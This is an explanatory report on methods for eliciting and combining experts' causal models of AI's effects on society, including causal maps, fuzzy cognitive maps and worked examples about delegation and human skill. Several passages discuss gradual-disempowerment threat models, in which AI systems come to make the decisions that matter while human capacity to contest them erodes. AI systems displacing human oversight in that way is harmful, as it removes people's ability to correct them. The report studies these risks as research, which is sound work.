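# How experts' causal models of AI's effects on society are elicited, compared and combined

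## What a causal model says that a probability does not

Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgments on questions that data cannot yet settle. Risk analysts, climate scientists and governments use it, and researchers have applied it widely to artificial intelligence. Experts are usually asked for the probability of an event or the year by which they expect it. In a smaller family of methods, with roots in political science, ecology, risk communication and philosophy, experts explain what they think causes what, and why. Their answer is a causal model, which may be a diagram, a set of arguments or a few equations.

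### Slow change and dated events

A forecasting question needs an event that a judge can later say did or did not happen. Many of the effects that people expect AI to have on society offer no such event. The best-known case is the thesis of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought. In this account, both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces that labour and thought, even if no AI system seizes power. Employers replace workers, AI-generated material fills the culture, and governments come to rely on automated administration. Losses in one domain make losses in the others more likely, until people can no longer reverse the process.

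Gradual loss of control is hard to date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, characterises it as having no single responsible agent and no "single defining event". *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an end state in which people still vote and governments still allocate budgets, but AI systems make the decisions that matter. In this scenario, the events a forecaster might name, such as a cancelled election, never take place.

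An expert could instead estimate when an indicator will reach a given level. Sahoo proposes several indicators, including how often people challenge the recommendations of AI systems, and the expert could estimate the year in which that rate will fall below one per cent. But officials might stop challenging an AI system because they can no longer find its errors, or because it makes fewer of them. The rate would be the same in both cases, so judging whether it is bad news requires a view about what caused it.

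### Concepts, links and loops

A causal map is a diagram of what a person believes causes what. Its points, called concepts, are things that can rise or fall, such as skill or delegation (the handing of tasks or decisions from people to AI systems). Its arrows, called links, run from cause to effect. A link is positive if more of the cause leads to more of the effect than there would otherwise have been, and negative if it leads to less. The mechanism behind a link is the chain of steps by which the person thinks the cause brings about the effect. Two people may both draw a negative link from delegation to skill, one because they think staff forget what they do not practise and the other because they think firms stop hiring trainees.

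Links can form a loop, and their signs determine what kind of loop it is. As a small change in one concept passes around the loop, each negative link reverses its direction and each positive link preserves it. If the product of the signs is positive, the loop is reinforcing: the change returns in its original direction and adds to itself, whether it began as a rise or a fall. If the product is negative, the loop is balancing, because the change returns reversed and works against itself. Many authors call these positive and negative feedback, but the terms do not mean good and bad.

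Researchers already disagree about feedback loops. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, use only reinforcing feedback and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who lose work or autonomy tend to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters in the United States went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. In a causal map, delegation raises grievance, grievance raises resistance, and resistance lowers delegation. This loop is balancing because it has one negative link. It may still be too weak to matter, and Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

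### Three experts

Three hypothetical experts, A, B and C, have each drawn a map using some or all of four concepts: delegation, human skill, the ability to check AI's work, and the power of AI providers. Human skill means people's capacity to do the work themselves. Different disciplines use "deskilling" to mean several things, but in this example it means the loss of that capacity through disuse.

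| Expert | Links | Loop | Product of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | delegation → skill (−); skill → delegation (−); skill → ability to check (+) | delegation → skill → delegation | (−)(−) = +, reinforcing |
| B | delegation → skill (−); delegation → provider power (+); provider power → delegation (+) | delegation → provider power → delegation | (+)(+) = +, reinforcing |
| C | delegation → skill (+); skill → delegation (−); skill → ability to check (+) | delegation → skill → delegation | (+)(−) = −, balancing |

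A thinks that delegating lowers people's skill and that less skilled people delegate more, so the loop reinforces itself. C agrees with A except on the sign of one link. C thinks that people who delegate gain skill by seeing good work done, and that they then need less help, so the loop corrects itself. B agrees with A that delegation lowers skill but gives the loss of skill no further effects. Money and influence drive B's map, in which more delegation makes providers more powerful and powerful providers secure more delegation.

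Suppose an interviewer asks A and B for the probability that by 2050 most public agencies will permanently depend on AI, and both answer 30 per cent. A survey would record agreement, but A and B would favour different policies. A would spend public money on skill, for instance through regular practice without AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, share A's worry that people who stop doing a task may lose the ability to judge whether an AI system has done it well. They suggest that a system for allotting work should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, purely to maintain their skills. On B's map this would achieve very little, because no arrow leaves skill. A better-trained workforce would change neither delegation nor the power of providers, and the only gain would be the small amount of work withheld from AI. B would turn to competition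 law, or to rules that let agencies switch suppliers. A's map has no arrow to or from provider power, so on that map these measures would be wasted effort.

### Which comes first

Authors who agree on the concepts can still order them differently. In Sahoo's single causal chain, delegation wears down human capacity, people without that capacity cannot contest what AI systems decide, and disempowerment becomes permanent because nobody can contest it. Here the loss of capacity causes the final loss of power. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) puts most of the loss of capacity after the loss of power. People hand over their decisions to a benign AI because it decides better than they do, institutions come to prefer its judgment to theirs, and skills such as critical thinking decay once people have stopped deciding for themselves.

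The causal order matters for policy. If Sahoo is right, protecting capacity helps keep people in control. If Krook is right, even a highly skilled population would hand over control, because the AI would still be better. Training would come too late in the causal chain to prevent this.

Human capacity may also have been declining before AI arrived, because of schooling, the news media or government. That decline would then be a cause of delegation from the start, as well as an effect. The starting level of capacity matters in Sahoo's equations, where capacity shrinks each year by up to 8 per cent through delegation, in proportion to the share of decisions delegated, and by a further 9 per cent if it goes unused. Delegation rises as capacity falls. According to Sahoo, a society that begins with high capacity can keep delegation in check, while one that begins with low capacity slides into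 complete delegation. Even this may be too hopeful, because the equations contain no term that increases capacity. Capacity can therefore hold steady only if delegation is exactly zero.

### A mechanism worked out in full

A sign on an arrow leaves a great deal open. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, took what is in effect A's loop and specified every step of it. Their model follows one person who faces many similar tasks. It has two moving quantities, the person's skill s and the share of tasks p that the person delegates, both between 0 and 1. The AI's skill a is fixed. In slightly simplified notation:

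rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − k·p·s]

rate of change of p = r·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The bracket in the equation for skill weighs learning from unaided work against decay from delegated work, where k is the strength of decay. The bracket in the equation for delegation compares the person's expected error with the AI's. When the person does worse than the AI, delegation grows at a speed set by r. The factors outside the brackets keep skill and delegation within their limits. The equations include both of A's negative links, since more delegation slows the growth of skill and more skill slows the growth of delegation.

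If delegation never changes, skill settles at the same level whatever its starting point. With k at 2, one of the paper's default values, someone who always delegates 40 per cent of tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.43, modestly lower than the 0.54 or so of someone who always delegates 30 per cent.

Suppose that delegation responds to results and both people start at a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's. The person who starts by delegating 30 per cent gains slightly more skill from practice than they lose from disuse, so they overtake the AI, rely on it less, and move towards full skill and no delegation. The person who starts by delegating 40 per cent loses slightly more than they gain, so they fall behind the AI, rely on it more, and move towards no skill and complete delegation. At this starting skill, the boundary between the two outcomes is delegating one third. Huang and Vishnoi prove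 that the system always has these two stable outcomes, with a single boundary between them, and that a more capable AI shifts the boundary so that more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome.

They also prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than if they had never used it, even if its help improved results at first. This result needs more caution because the model assumes that anyone who practises alone approaches perfect performance, and so in time overtakes any imperfect AI. If people cannot overtake the AI, their skill still decays, but their output does not necessarily suffer.

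C would object that people learn from the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi test this by adding a pull of strength b towards the AI's level of skill. The floor of the low-skill outcome rises from zero to b·a/(b + k), but the outcome does not disappear. The extended equation also suggests how A and C could both be right. With b at 4, a at 0.5 and k at 2, more delegation speeds up the growth of skill in anyone below 0.2 and slows it in anyone above. Beginners would fit C's map and more experienced workers would fit A's, but a map with one sign per arrow cannot show both effects.

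The paper presents its model as a stylised account of qualitative behaviour and does not calibrate it to real people. The model concerns individual learners, so a claim about whole societies would need a further argument. It also omits the power of providers, and B could accept all its theorems without changing any arrows in B's own causal model.

### The case for asking about causes

The case for eliciting causal models has four premises:

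1. Policy acts on causes.
2. Equal probabilities can hide different causes.
3. Experts can report their causal beliefs.
4. Analysts can compare and combine those reports.

Even though policy acts on causes, a decision-maker does not seem to need causal maps to choose from a short list of policies when the outcome is near and well defined. The choice requires the probability of the outcome under each policy, which experts can forecast directly. Expert A might give 30 per cent with no new policy, 15 per cent with training and 30 per cent with limits on providers, while expert B might give 30, 30 and 15. These forecasts show where the two disagree without a map. Decision-makers can also score the forecasts once the outcome is known, and forecasts supply magnitudes, which a map of plus and minus signs lacks.

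The list of policies is rarely short, though. Ten measures that a government may or may not adopt give 1,024 combinations, and no expert will forecast them all. Someone who knows that B's loop includes provider power can work out the direction of the effect B would expect from a measure, even if nobody asked B about it.

The word "conditional" is also ambiguous. Suppose that governments introduce training mainly where skills have already collapsed. An expert could then give a higher probability of dependence for countries with training than for countries without it, while believing that training helps everywhere. The decision-maker wants to know what adopting the policy would do, and an expert cannot estimate that without some view of what causes what. The forecasts that were supposed to replace the causal model therefore already depend on one, which the expert has not been asked to disclose.

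A forecast about lasting dependence on AI in 2050 cannot be scored for decades. If experts also state the causal links behind the forecast, others can test some of them sooner. For example, a trial of a few months can measure whether people who delegate a task to AI become worse at doing it alone.

As the example of A and B shows, experts can give the same probability while assuming different causes. How often real experts do this is an empirical question. Unequal probabilities are not much more informative about causes. Forecasting studies have found a large gap between the probabilities given by sceptics and those given by experts concerned about AI catastrophe, but the size of the gap does not show which causal links the two groups dispute.

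The premises about reporting and combining are less certain. People can be mistaken about what influences their own judgments, and two experts who both write "skill" on a map may mean different things by it. The rest of this report tests both premises against the methods researchers have used.

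## Causal maps drawn from interviews and documents

Several of the first causal maps described the beliefs of people whom nobody could interview, so researchers had to rely on records of what those people had said. *Structure of decision* (1976), edited by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, collected studies of how policy-makers reason, including one of the British Eastern Committee's deliberations in 1918 and another of Gouverneur Morris at the convention that drafted the United States constitution. Axelrod and his contributors wanted to learn whether policy-makers act in line with their own causal beliefs, and whether an analyst who knows those beliefs can predict what they will do. They called their diagrams cognitive maps, although every arrow in them represents a causal link.

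### From sentences to signed links

A coder breaks the text into simple assertions, each with a cause concept, a link and an effect concept. The cause is generally a policy option, and the effect is an objective or a state of affairs that the speaker values. The coder marks the link as positive, negative or neutral. Suppose expert A told a parliamentary committee that younger inspectors can no longer write reports themselves because software has been doing it for them. The coder would enter a negative link from "delegation" to "skill".

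Coding statements as causal links loses some of their meaning. Causal Map, a company that makes mapping software, gives the example of one person who ate less and felt lethargic and another who began to eat adequately and felt livelier. Most coders would record both statements as the same link, from amount eaten to energy. That is reasonable for food, where the effect reverses with the cause. But a negative link from software use to the ability to write reports also implies that an inspector who lost this ability would regain it when the software is switched off, which may not happen.

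Next, the coder merges assertions that share a cause and an effect, and joins the results into one map. A 1979 review of the book, put online by the Dutch statistical society VVSOR (2020), praises the coding rules, which fill an appendix and let other researchers repeat the work. The reviewer also finds the reliability of the coding satisfactory, but complains that the book never fully explains the merging. This gap matters when speakers contradict themselves, because the map then depends on how the coder handles the contradiction. If A also remarked that a trainee had learned a lot from AI, the coder could keep the more frequent sign, mark the link as ambiguous, or split skill into trainees' skill and experienced staff's skill.

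### Reading a policy off a map

To find an indirect effect, the analyst multiplies the signs along the path. On A's map, the only path from delegation to the ability to check AI's work runs through skill, so the indirect effect is (−)(+) = −. A therefore expects more delegation to leave people less able to check AI's work, although A drew no arrow directly between them.

The analyst can add a policy as a further concept. For example, a rule might require inspectors to write every tenth report unaided. The rule lowers delegation, so the path runs from the rule through delegation and skill to the ability to check, and the overall effect is positive: (−)(−)(+) = +. A path may not include a concept twice, so the analyst considers A's loop separately. Here the loop strengthens the rule's effect, because inspectors who regain skill will also delegate less.

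The multiplication is valid only if "skill" means the same thing in both links. Delegation might reduce skill at drafting, while checking depends on knowledge of the regulations. The chain would then be false even though both of A's links are true. An interviewer can guard against this by reading the whole chain back to A.

Paths can also conflict. Suppose A adds that people who use AI every day learn what mistakes it makes, so delegation also directly raises the ability to check. The direct path is positive and the path through skill is negative, so the signs alone cannot determine the total effect. A could say which path is stronger, and fuzzy cognitive maps build on such answers. Even without an answer, the analyst knows that A's view of delegation depends on this comparison. The two paths may also act at different speeds. If people learn the AI's mistakes within weeks but lose skill over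 years, their ability to check will first rise and then fall.

Under Axelrod's test, a policy-maker is consistent if they choose an option whose total effect on what they value is positive. The VVSOR reviewer points out that several options may pass. On A's map, both the practice rule and a training budget raise the ability to check, and nothing ranks one above the other. One of the book's appendices contains a possible remedy, a lexicographic procedure that compares the options on the most important value and uses the next value only to break a tie. Montibeller and Belton (2006) observe in *Causal maps and the evaluation of decision options* that a group sometimes settles on a direction through negotiation, and that in other cases a more formal evaluation helps.

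One chapter of the book tests the method's ability to forecast. Before Syria intervened in Jordan in 1970, experts had drawn a map for a hypothetical crisis. Matthew Bonham and Michael Shapiro later compared it with a map of the real crisis, and the reviewer found the match striking. But this is one case, and because experts produced both maps, the match is better evidence that their reasoning was stable than that it was correct.

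### Asking a living expert

An arrow missing from a coded document is hard to interpret. B's map has no arrow leaving skill, which is why training looked almost useless on it. If a coder had taken that map from a speech about competition law, B might have had no occasion to mention what skill affects. A coder can record a neutral link when a speaker denies an effect, but has nothing to record when the speaker doesn't mention it. In an interview, the interviewer can ask the expert whether a missing arrow means there is no effect.

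Laukkanen (2012), in *Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies*, distinguishes methods by how much structure the researcher imposes. The least structured is free drawing, in which experts choose their own concepts and draw their own arrows. It takes one sitting and little preparation, but the researcher must later decide whether, for example, one expert's "skill" means the same thing as another's "professional judgment". Experts also tend to leave out whatever they find too obvious to write down. And because people often tell a causal story from beginning to end, they can easily omit the arrow that closes a feedback loop.

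In a laddering interview, the researcher starts from one concept and keeps asking "what leads to that?" and "what follows?". When asked what leads to the ability to check AI's work, A says skill. The next two questions about causes lead A to say that delegation reduces skill and that lack of skill leads to delegation, which completes a loop. Risk managers call the backward half of this procedure the fishbone method. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes it as repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?".

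What laddering uncovers depends on the concept it starts from. B has no arrow to the ability to check, so the same opening question would get nothing from B, and the interviewer would not hear about the power of providers. Laddering also takes a skilled interviewer. According to Banxia's guide to mapping, *Capture, explore, gain understanding of ideas*, beginners struggle to listen while remembering the rules for drawing, and they often abandon the map for ordinary notes or miss important points of view. Recording the interview and coding it afterwards avoids this problem, but it requires transcription, coding and a second meeting so the expert can correct the result.

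A fixed list removes most of the interviewer's discretion. The researcher chooses the concepts and asks about every ordered pair: does a rise in this one directly raise, lower or leave unchanged that one? With n concepts there are n(n − 1) questions, so four concepts need 12 judgments. A's answers would look like this, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns:

| | Delegation | Skill | Ability to check | Provider power |
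|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | | − | 0 | 0 |
| Skill | − | | + | 0 |
| Ability to check | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Provider power | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Nine of the 12 answers are zeros. In a free drawing, those pairs would have no arrows, and nobody could tell whether A had considered them. However, the number of pairs rises steeply as concepts are added. Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra analysed causal relations among 14 ethical challenges of generative AI across three groups of stakeholders, and 14 items make 182 ordered pairs. Twenty concepts make 380, which would take more than an hour and a half at 15 seconds each. Laukkanen's concept-pool method is a compromise in which experts pick the concepts they consider relevant from a common pool. An expert who picks eight out of 20 has 56 pairs to judge.

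Experts can easily overlook the word "directly" in the question. A might say that delegation lowers the ability to check while thinking of its effect through skill, and the map would then count that effect twice. Analysts can instead fill in the table themselves, as in the cross-impact method described in Cascade Institute's *Research Methods*. They break an expert's mechanisms into direct effects between pairs of concepts and use the table to find the indirect effects and feedbacks. Neither version can recover a concept that is missing from the list. If the researcher had compiled the list from A's map alone, B could not have expressed B's own loop.

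Group workshops produce a single map in a session or two, although they need a facilitator and several busy people in the same room. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose two versions in *Artificial Canaries*. Experts can draw individual graphs and then agree on a shared one in a mediated discussion, or they can draw one graph together from the start, voting if necessary. Voting is risky because it can remove loops that some experts consider important. If A, B and C voted on each link, two would support a negative link from delegation to skill, and two would support each of the links leaving skill. Only B would vote for the links to and from provider power. The majority's map would be identical to A's, with neither of the rival loops.

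Researchers can also merge maps that individuals have already made, as Bougon and colleagues did in 1977 with maps from members of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra. Causal Map (2025) warns that it is unclear what a merged map represents. A map that a group has agreed on can plausibly represent what the group thinks, but a merged one may contain chains of reasoning that no member has ever followed. The same expert can also produce different maps depending on which of these procedures researchers use.

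### Maps of AI's risks and progress

Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. They say its advantages include accounting for interactions between events and letting people take part remotely and anonymously. They could name only two earlier applications to AI, one by Cremer and Whittlestone and the other a study by Losi of feedback loops in AI regulation. Causal mapping studies of AI differ a good deal in how much of each map comes from the experts.

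For *Causal Mapping of the Risks of Using Generative AI in Software Development*, Hein, Persson and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers and managers in three Danish software organisations that were beginning to use generative AI. They drew both the concepts and the links in their maps from how the interviewees explained the risks. A year later they returned to validate the maps with representatives of each organisation.

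The organisations described a causal loop of mistrust of AI, insufficient validation of its output, and inadequate or insecure output. They could never be certain that AI-generated code was valid. They also named similar root risks, such as a lack of AI competencies, which cause other risks but are not caused by any. They differed more over the risks at the end of the causal chains, which cause no others. If their shared explanations are right, the same training might help all three organisations, even though they worry about different consequences.

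In maps like these, each arrow means that one risk causes another, so there are no negative links and every feedback loop is reinforcing. Such a map can't show, for example, that a developer who mistrusts an AI tool might check the code it writes more carefully, catch more faults and come to trust the tool again. That is a balancing loop, which needs a negative link from mistrust to insufficient validation. Jedlička's criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the forces pushing back would apply to any map of this kind. Interviewers can avoid the problem by asking what reduces each risk as well as what causes it.

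Hein and colleagues compared the organisations with one another but did not compare individuals. Two of them had previously worked on *Explaining Software Project Risks in Agile Teams* (2023), in which Hein, Persson and Nielsen mapped the explanations of six roles in one software team and found explanations specific to each role. They cautioned teams against managing only the risks that hold for the team in general. A developer and a manager at one of the Danish organisations may likewise have disagreed in ways that a map of the whole organisation would hide.

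Cremer and Whittlestone mapped progress in AI itself. They argue that surveys of when AI will reach some level cannot explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. They propose to collect milestones from experts, map how the milestones depend on each other, and look for "canaries", early warning signs of larger changes. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that later progress has to pass through. They would ask machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, rather than about the milestones on the way to human-level AI, a question outside those researchers' expertise. Each limitation would then be turned into a milestone.

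Their trial used interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, who had described what kept machine learning from human-level performance. The experts supplied the concepts, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows themselves and call the map "far from definitive". It yielded three candidate canaries: representations that separate the elements of an input so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that cannot be observed. The arrows are hypotheses about the order of progress. One leads from the first canary to mathematical reasoning, and researchers can now test it by checking whether systems that reason mathematically have such representations. Nobody asked the 25 experts to draw arrows, so the trial cannot show where they would have disagreed about them.

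*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) took even less of its causal structure from experts. The three authors built their framework from a literature review. In it, structural conditions such as concentrated power and weak governance support mechanisms that amplify risk, such as rebound effects, and these mechanisms lead to harms. The authors then interviewed six people, two each for case studies on agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They state that the interviews illustrate the framework and are not primary evidence. The first author also coded the transcripts using categories from the framework, which made it hard for an interviewee to overturn the framework.

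The assessment includes a loop from deskilling to dependency on AI, which resembles A's loop between skill and delegation. The resemblance may be only partial, because Schön and colleagues count the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among AI's harms and so may mean a broader loss than A, who has individual capacity in mind. The loop represents three authors' reading of the literature, so it does not show that the six interviewees agree with A. To find out whether they believe in the loop, an analyst would have to ask each of them for a map.

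### Thresholds, delays and conditions

The plus and minus signs in all these maps arguably leave out too much, because an effect may begin only past a threshold, arrive years late, or depend on circumstances. Several extensions address this, and some take little extra work.

Conditions are often the easiest to add. If delegation speeds up learning in beginners but slows it in experienced workers, as in Huang and Vishnoi's extended model, the analyst can split skill into beginners' skill and experienced workers' skill, then draw a positive link from delegation to the first and a negative link to the second. Some conditions involve combinations of causes. If people can check AI's work only when they have both skill and access to the system's records, more skill doesn't help those without access, but multiplying signs would wrongly predict an improvement. Cremer and Whittlestone let experts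 mark an arrow as a necessary condition, which covers this case, and also specify that a relationship is nonlinear.

The expert can show delays by writing a rough time beside each arrow. Cremer and Whittlestone leave timescales to future work, although they aim to provide early warnings, which are of little use if the event follows within a week.

Thresholds are harder to find, but even a map that shows only the signs of influences can indicate that one exists. Analysts can use cross-impact tables to look for stable configurations, in which every concept is at the level the others push it toward. Suppose each concept can be only high or low. A's map has two stable configurations, one with high delegation, low skill and little ability to check, and the other with all three reversed, so there must be a tipping point somewhere between them. C's map has no such configuration, because high delegation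 raises skill, high skill lowers delegation, low delegation then lowers skill, and low skill raises delegation again. C's society can settle only at some intermediate level. To locate that level, or A's tipping point, the analyst needs numbers. In *Causal Modeling with Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Osoba and Kosko (2019) describe maps with degrees of influence and nonlinear dynamics, which analysts can run as simulations.

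Each added detail takes more of the expert's time. Asking about strength, delay and conditions for every ordered pair of 20 concepts would add 1,140 answers to the original 380. An interviewer who collects the signs first can ask the extra questions only about the arrows the expert has drawn. For A, with three arrows, that means nine more questions.

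## Fuzzy cognitive maps

A map with only plus and minus signs cannot show which of two opposing paths is stronger or where a tipping point lies. In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko proposed fuzzy cognitive maps, which give every link a strength and every concept a value, so that an analyst can run the map step by step and see how the values change. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) reports that his first published example described the prospects for peace in the Middle East and drew on a newspaper column by Henry Kissinger.

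The word "fuzzy" refers to degree, so a link strength of 0.3 means a weak influence, not a 30 per cent chance of a strong one.

### How a map runs

The link from concept i to concept j has a strength e_ij between −1 and 1, with zero for no link. Each concept also has a value x that can change at every step. To find the next value of concept j, the analyst multiplies the current value of each cause by the strength of its link, adds these products to the concept's own current value, and passes the total through a squashing function f, which keeps it within fixed limits:

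x_j(t + 1) = f( x_j(t) + Σ_i e_ij · x_i(t) )

All concepts update at the same time. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) gives Kosko's own formula, which leaves out the x_j(t) inside the brackets. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) lists the formula without this term as the basic rule and the one with it as an extension. Under the extended rule, a concept tends to keep its level until something changes it, whereas under the basic rule it falls back as soon as its causes stop acting.

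A run may reach a fixed point, where the state stops changing, or a limit cycle, where the same sequence of states repeats. It may also continue without ever repeating. The starting states that lead to the same ending form that ending's basin of attraction, so a tipping point is a border between two basins.

In a what-if run, the analyst either changes the starting state, which suits a temporary shock, or holds a concept at a chosen value throughout the run, which suits a lasting policy, and then compares the endings. *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) concedes that working backwards from a given ending is harder. To find out what leads to it, the analyst may have to try a wide range of starting states, and a map of 15 concepts that are each on or off has 32,768 of them.

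### Running the maps of A and C

In this example, every link in the three experts' maps has a strength of −1 or 1, and every value is −1, 0 or 1, meaning below, at or above today's level. The squashing function is the sign function, which turns positive totals into 1 and negative totals into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. Both runs use the extended rule and start with delegation at 1 and everything else at 0.

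| Step | A: delegation | A: skill | A: ability to check | C: delegation | C: skill | C: ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

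On A's map, skill at step 1 is sign(0 − 1) = −1. This lowers the ability to check one step later, and after that nothing changes. If delegation had started at −1, the run would have ended in the other of A's two stable configurations.

A what-if run also reproduces the disagreement between A and B about training. If a government holds skill at 1, starting from A's fixed point, delegation falls to 0 and then to −1, and the ability to check rises to 1. The same policy changes no other variable on B's map.

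C's map never settles. By step 8, delegation and skill have returned to their starting values, but the ability to check is −1 instead of 0. The complete state at step 11 is the same as at step 3, so the map then repeats every eight steps.

C probably doesn't believe in this cycle. C said only that people who delegate gain skill and then need less help. By step 2 delegation has returned to today's level, and C might expect the process to stop around there. But skill is still at 1, because the sign function doesn't allow fractional values such as 0.3, and this high skill pushes delegation down to −1. Each concept's value also depends on the others' values one step earlier, which makes overshooting more likely.

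Changing the rule can test this suspicion. Under the basic rule, C's cycle shrinks to four steps, and A's map begins to cycle too. A's map alternates between a state in which only skill is low and one in which delegation is high, the ability to check is low and skill is back at today's level. A's map has no balancing loop, and A described nothing like this alternation.

The analyst can also keep the extended rule and replace the sign function with tanh(0.6x), a smooth curve that gives small inputs small effects. A's map still settles in the bad outcome, now at 0.66 for delegation and −0.66 for the other two. C's swings die away, and every concept returns to zero. Before the function is applied, each step rotates C's pair of values for delegation and skill by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2. Eight rotations make a full circle, which explains the eight steps. Multiplying by 0.6 more than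 cancels the stretch, as would any factor below about 0.71.

A real society could still cycle as C's map does. If delegation took several years to respond to skill, the delay might make it overshoot. The analyst would need to ask C about delays.

### Turning words into strengths

Few experts think of a cause's strength as a decimal, so analysts usually let them answer in words. In *How to Promote Urban Intelligent Transportation*, five experts rated the links on a nine-level verbal scale. *From Distance Learning to Integrated Digital Learning*, on student engagement during the pandemic, uses terms such as "low", "high" and "very high". In fuzzy logic, each term covers a range of numbers. For example, 0.75 might fit "strongly" perfectly, 0.6 partly and 0.5 not at all. The analyst could then enter 0.75, the middle of the range, as the strength of the link.

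When paths conflict, the conversion from words to numbers can decide whether the net effect is positive or negative. In the last section, A considered adding a direct positive link from delegation to the ability to check. Suppose A rates this link moderate (0.5) and both links on the path through skill strong (−0.75 and 0.75). Multiplying along the path and adding the direct link gives −0.56 + 0.50 = −0.06, a slight loss. If the analyst had translated "strong" as 0.70, the result would be −0.49 + 0.50 = 0.01, a slight gain.

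The gap can become much wider when the squashing function also varies. Under the basic rule, with delegation held at 1 and "strong" at 0.75, the sign function gives the ability to check a value of −1, a complete loss. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), gives it 0.02, although A has said the same thing in both cases. The accurate conclusion is that A's two paths roughly cancel, which an analyst can discover by varying the strengths a little and running the map again.

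In other cases, the exact strengths may matter less. Osoba and Kosko built a map of conflict between the United States and China, then replaced every strength with −1, 0 or 1, and found that the map ended in similar states. Larger changes to the links have larger effects. Adigun and colleagues generated seven altered versions of a 13-concept map of stroke risk. One version had only a fixed point, and another had only a three-step cycle. A third ended in either a five-step cycle or one of two fixed points, depending on its starting state. But their procedure could delete links or reverse their signs at random, so these versions differ far more than the maps of one expert who wavers between "moderately" and "strongly".

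### What is proved about convergence

Many analysts prefer the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), to the sign function or the hyperbolic tangent. It keeps values between 0 and 1, and λ sets its steepness. The survey reports a theorem that a sigmoid map has a single, stable fixed point if λ is small enough and can have several if λ is large enough. There is exactly one fixed point if the square root of the sum of all squared link strengths is below 4/λ. This condition is easy to check, and it works because the sigmoid's slope is never more than λ/4, so each step brings any two states closer together.

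A's three links of strength 1 give √3, about 1.73, which is well below the limit of 4 at λ = 1. Under the basic rule, A's map therefore ends with delegation at 0.40, skill at 0.40 and the ability to check at 0.60, whatever the starting state. It no longer has a tipping point, and regains one only when λ is nearly 6. C's map no longer cycles and ends at 0.36, 0.59 and 0.64.

These values are also easy to misread. In A's map, the 0.60 for the ability to check looks like an improvement, although A expects that ability to decline. On this scale, a concept with no causes settles at 0.5, and any positive link from a concept above zero pushes it higher. Neither 0.5 nor zero means "as today". One remedy the survey recommends is a method that treats values as changes in a quantity, as the hand-calculated runs of A and C did.

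To see how common the problem is, the survey tested 10,000 random maps of 2 to 20 concepts, with 100 starting states for each. At λ = 1, which it describes as the default in the field, every map had a single fixed point under both the basic and the extended rule. Raising λ to as much as 5 helped, but many maps with fewer than ten concepts still had only one fixed point under the basic rule, and higher values of λ pushed the concepts' values towards 0 or 1. A published map of European freshwater resources, with 17 links among nine concepts, has the same problem and reaches the same state within five steps wherever it starts.

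The survey's conclusion that such maps are useless for simulation holds for studies that alter only the starting values, but it is too broad for what-if runs that hold a concept fixed. Fixing a concept changes the system and so can change the final values. At λ = 1, A's skill ends at 0.27 if delegation is held at 1, and at 0.50 if it is held at 0.

The survey's preferred solution is a rule that mixes the starting state into every step:

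x(t + 1) = φ · f(weighted causes) + (1 − φ) · x(0)

Here φ lies between 0 and 1. When φ is below 1, two different starting states can never reach the same fixed point, because rearranging the equation at a fixed point gives exactly one x(0). A and C disagree about whether society recovers from a temporary surge in delegation, but under this rule the surge has a permanent effect whatever the map looks like.

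Other mistakes on the survey's list include building maps without experts in the subject, choosing link strengths arbitrarily, and never checking a map against new evidence. Theorists have also made mistakes, and several papers cited one generalisation of the convergence conditions before numerical counterexamples refuted it.

### Uses on AI

Researchers have made fuzzy cognitive maps of stroke, smart transport and freshwater, but no published study appears to have elicited experts' maps of how AI changes society as a whole. The closest studies either drew their map from a text or asked about a single institution.

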